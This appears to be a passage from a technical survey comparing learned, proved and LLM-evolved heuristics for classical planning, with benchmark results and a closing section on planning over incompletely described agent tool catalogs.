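### Results against standard planners

Pereira and colleagues used 900 tasks from ten domains of a 2023 planning competition and 270 tasks from three new domains. They had not published the new domains, so the model can't have seen them in training. Each planner had 300 seconds per task. The three Scorpion rows differ only in the heuristic.

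| Planner | Competition tasks | New tasks | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion, no guidance | 157 | 9 | 166 |
| Scorpion, LM-cut heuristic | 198 | 11 | 209 |
| Scorpion, recommended heuristic | 221 | 51 | 272 |
| LeanPlan | 281 | 67 | 348 |

More than half of LeanPlan's lead of 76 tasks comes from one domain, Spanner, where it solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. In Spanner, a worker has to collect single-use spanners to tighten nuts, and LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still solved more of the competition tasks than Scorpion, 209 to 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains, including the lift domain (40 to 37).

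On the 211 competition tasks that both LeanPlan and Scorpion solved, LeanPlan expanded fewer states on 152 and more on 55. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

The agent produced an accepted proof in all 13 domains, with one run per domain. The certificate rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, all in a domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three.

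### Heuristics that cannot overestimate by design

Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, avoid writing a proof for each heuristic. Their language model writes a program that picks a small set of facts about a task, called a pattern, and the planner solves a simplified task that tracks only those facts. Every real plan also works in the simplified task, so the lowest-cost plan there can't cost more than the lowest-cost real plan. The planner divides each action's cost among several patterns so it can add up their estimates without counting any cost twice.

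A badly chosen pattern can weaken the heuristic but cannot make it inadmissible. The programs matched or beat the best of five baselines in four of seven domains.

*Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) uses a neural network to choose how to divide the costs in each state. The resulting plans cost the same as those found with other admissible heuristics. The network reduced the number of expansions, but it ran so slowly that faster baselines outperformed it in every domain.

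### Training a network by the update rule

A neural network can also learn h from the rules alone, without solved examples. Training repeatedly moves its estimate for a state s toward

h(s) = min over actions of [cost + h(next state)]

with h = 0 at the goal. Mendes and Ritter's training target has the same form.

Suppose an untrained network guesses h(A) = 7 and h(B) = 5 in the parcel example, where the true values are 4 and 5. The links from the start cost 2 and 3 cents, so the update gives

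h(S) = min(2 + 7, 3 + 5) = 8

The true value is 6. The update used one real price and one guess, so the error at A carried over to S.

Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, reduce this problem with a limited-horizon search. They run a short search from s, take the states at its edge, and add each one's estimate to the full path cost of reaching it. In the parcel example, a search that expands S, A and B reaches the goal, so the update gives

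h(S) = min(2 + 4 + 0, 3 + 5 + 0) = 6

The researchers tested both updates on Rubik's Cube, a 35-tile sliding puzzle and Lights Out, where the goal is to switch off a grid of lights. On Lights Out, the single-step network solved 5 to 13% of the problems, and the limited-horizon networks did better at every setting. For one sliding puzzle state with nearly every tile in place, the single-step network estimated 3.1 remaining moves, while the limited-horizon networks estimated 15 to 16.

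The longer update accounts for only part of the gains. Hadar and colleagues also trained networks with the single-step update, using the search only to pick training states. On Rubik's Cube, these networks did better than the full method, so much of the benefit there came from training on the kinds of states a search visits.

Training took 3 to 12 days on one graphics card, depending on the puzzle. Nothing prevents the finished network from overestimating.

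### Evolving heuristic code without proofs

Two papers from May 2026 have language models write heuristics as ordinary code. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) searches for one heuristic for all domains. Over 320 rounds, language models rewrote C++ programs, and the system kept a varied set of good ones, from slow and accurate to fast and rough. A run cost $16 to $33. The best program solved 368 of 720 unseen tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics.

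The lead of 16 tasks is probably somewhat inflated, because the paper highlights the programs that did best on the test tasks. The search was also greedy, using h alone, so it did not try to find an optimal plan. Another evolved program returned exactly the same estimates as a well-known heuristic but computed them faster, and solved 352 tasks compared with 350 for the original.

*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) covers problems where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones using a library of methods, which is closer to how people describe workflows. With the model and search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain, the generated heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems, while two standard heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130. The count of 143 still takes the best of the chosen model's programs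 on each problem, which a user couldn't know beforehand.

Picking the best result from all the models afterward raised the total to 155 and reduced expansions on 81% of the problems shared with the stronger standard heuristic. The setup fixed in advance expanded about as many points as that heuristic. Only 563 of the 928 generated programs passed a basic check that the planner could load them.

### What each route gives up, and what a new price requires

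| Route | What it gives up | After a price change |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPlan | Generality: one domain at a time, and every action costs 1 | A new formula and proof, unless the proof already covers prices |
| Generated patterns | Generality: one program per domain | Recomputed tables |
| Trained network | The guarantee, and speed per evaluation | Retraining |
| Evolved code | The guarantee | Nothing if the code reads prices, but the estimates may get worse |

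LeanPlan handles only actions of equal cost, but tool calls differ in price. Multiplying h by the price of the cheapest action keeps it admissible, but the estimate is weak when prices vary a lot.

A better approach would put the prices into the formula. For the lift, that gives

h = (board + leave) × W + leave × R + move × F

where each word stands for that action's price. The same argument shows that no action lowers h by more than its own price, whatever the prices are. One proof would then cover every later price change, including the cuts that made the old estimate unsafe in the parcel example. Pereira and colleagues leave action costs to future work.

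A trained network has no such formula to adjust, so it needs more training to reflect a new price. If the price of reading the shipping notice falls from 5 cents to 1, the network still returns 6 for the start of the parcel problem, although the true cost is now 4.

### Tools whose effects nobody wrote down

All these tests use planning problems with complete written rules, and LeanPlan's proof holds only for the rules as written. If the shop's order database returns the delivery date but its description mentions only an order number, a heuristic proved for that description would count an unnecessary tracking call and overestimate the real cost.

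Most tool catalogs leave out this kind of information. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Only 234 declared the format of their output, and only 325 used the optional annotations, which can mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

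In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) automatically build a planning model from such a catalog. Their system, CGAP, matches tools by the names of their inputs and outputs, so a weather tool that needs a latitude can follow a city lookup that returns one. A language model turns the user's request into goals, and breadth-first search finds the shortest plan.

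The planning model records only that a latitude is available, not which city it belongs to. For a request about the weather in Paris and Nice, the plan has five actions, but completing the task takes seven calls. A language model adds the missing calls, and ordinary code checks that they don't break the plan.

CGAP beat a plain tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons across three models, by 5 to 29 points. Its largest gains were on tasks with hidden conditions, such as needing cellular service to send a message. Shrestha and colleagues wrote the rules for these conditions by hand. With the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, CGAP scored 98.4 on these tasks and the plain agent scored 62.8, or 79.6 when given the same rules as notes. Replacing the search with a plan written by a language model lowered scores by 4 to 17 points with the two open models and by less than 5 with the stronger GPT-5 mini.

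The researchers also prove that completing a request takes at least as many successful calls as the plan has actions, so the plan's length could serve as an admissible h for counting calls if the catalog is accurate. They don't use it, because it is too low for requests about several cities or customers.

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) have a language model infer what each tool requires and produces. Their earlier system, ToolChoiceConfusion, needed people to write these descriptions. In a test with 100 synthetic tools, agents solved 98% of tasks with the inferred descriptions, 99% with handwritten ones and 78% when they saw every tool.

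With descriptions inferred from documentation alone, the system offered the right next tool in 84% of steps. The documentation might list a calendar search's output as a list of events, for example, when the next tool needs one event's identifier. Adding records of the data available before and after each call raised the figure to 100%. These records came mostly from correct runs of the benchmark's tasks, and the tools were mock versions. Real logs contain failures and leave out rarely used functions, so descriptions inferred from them would probably be less complete.
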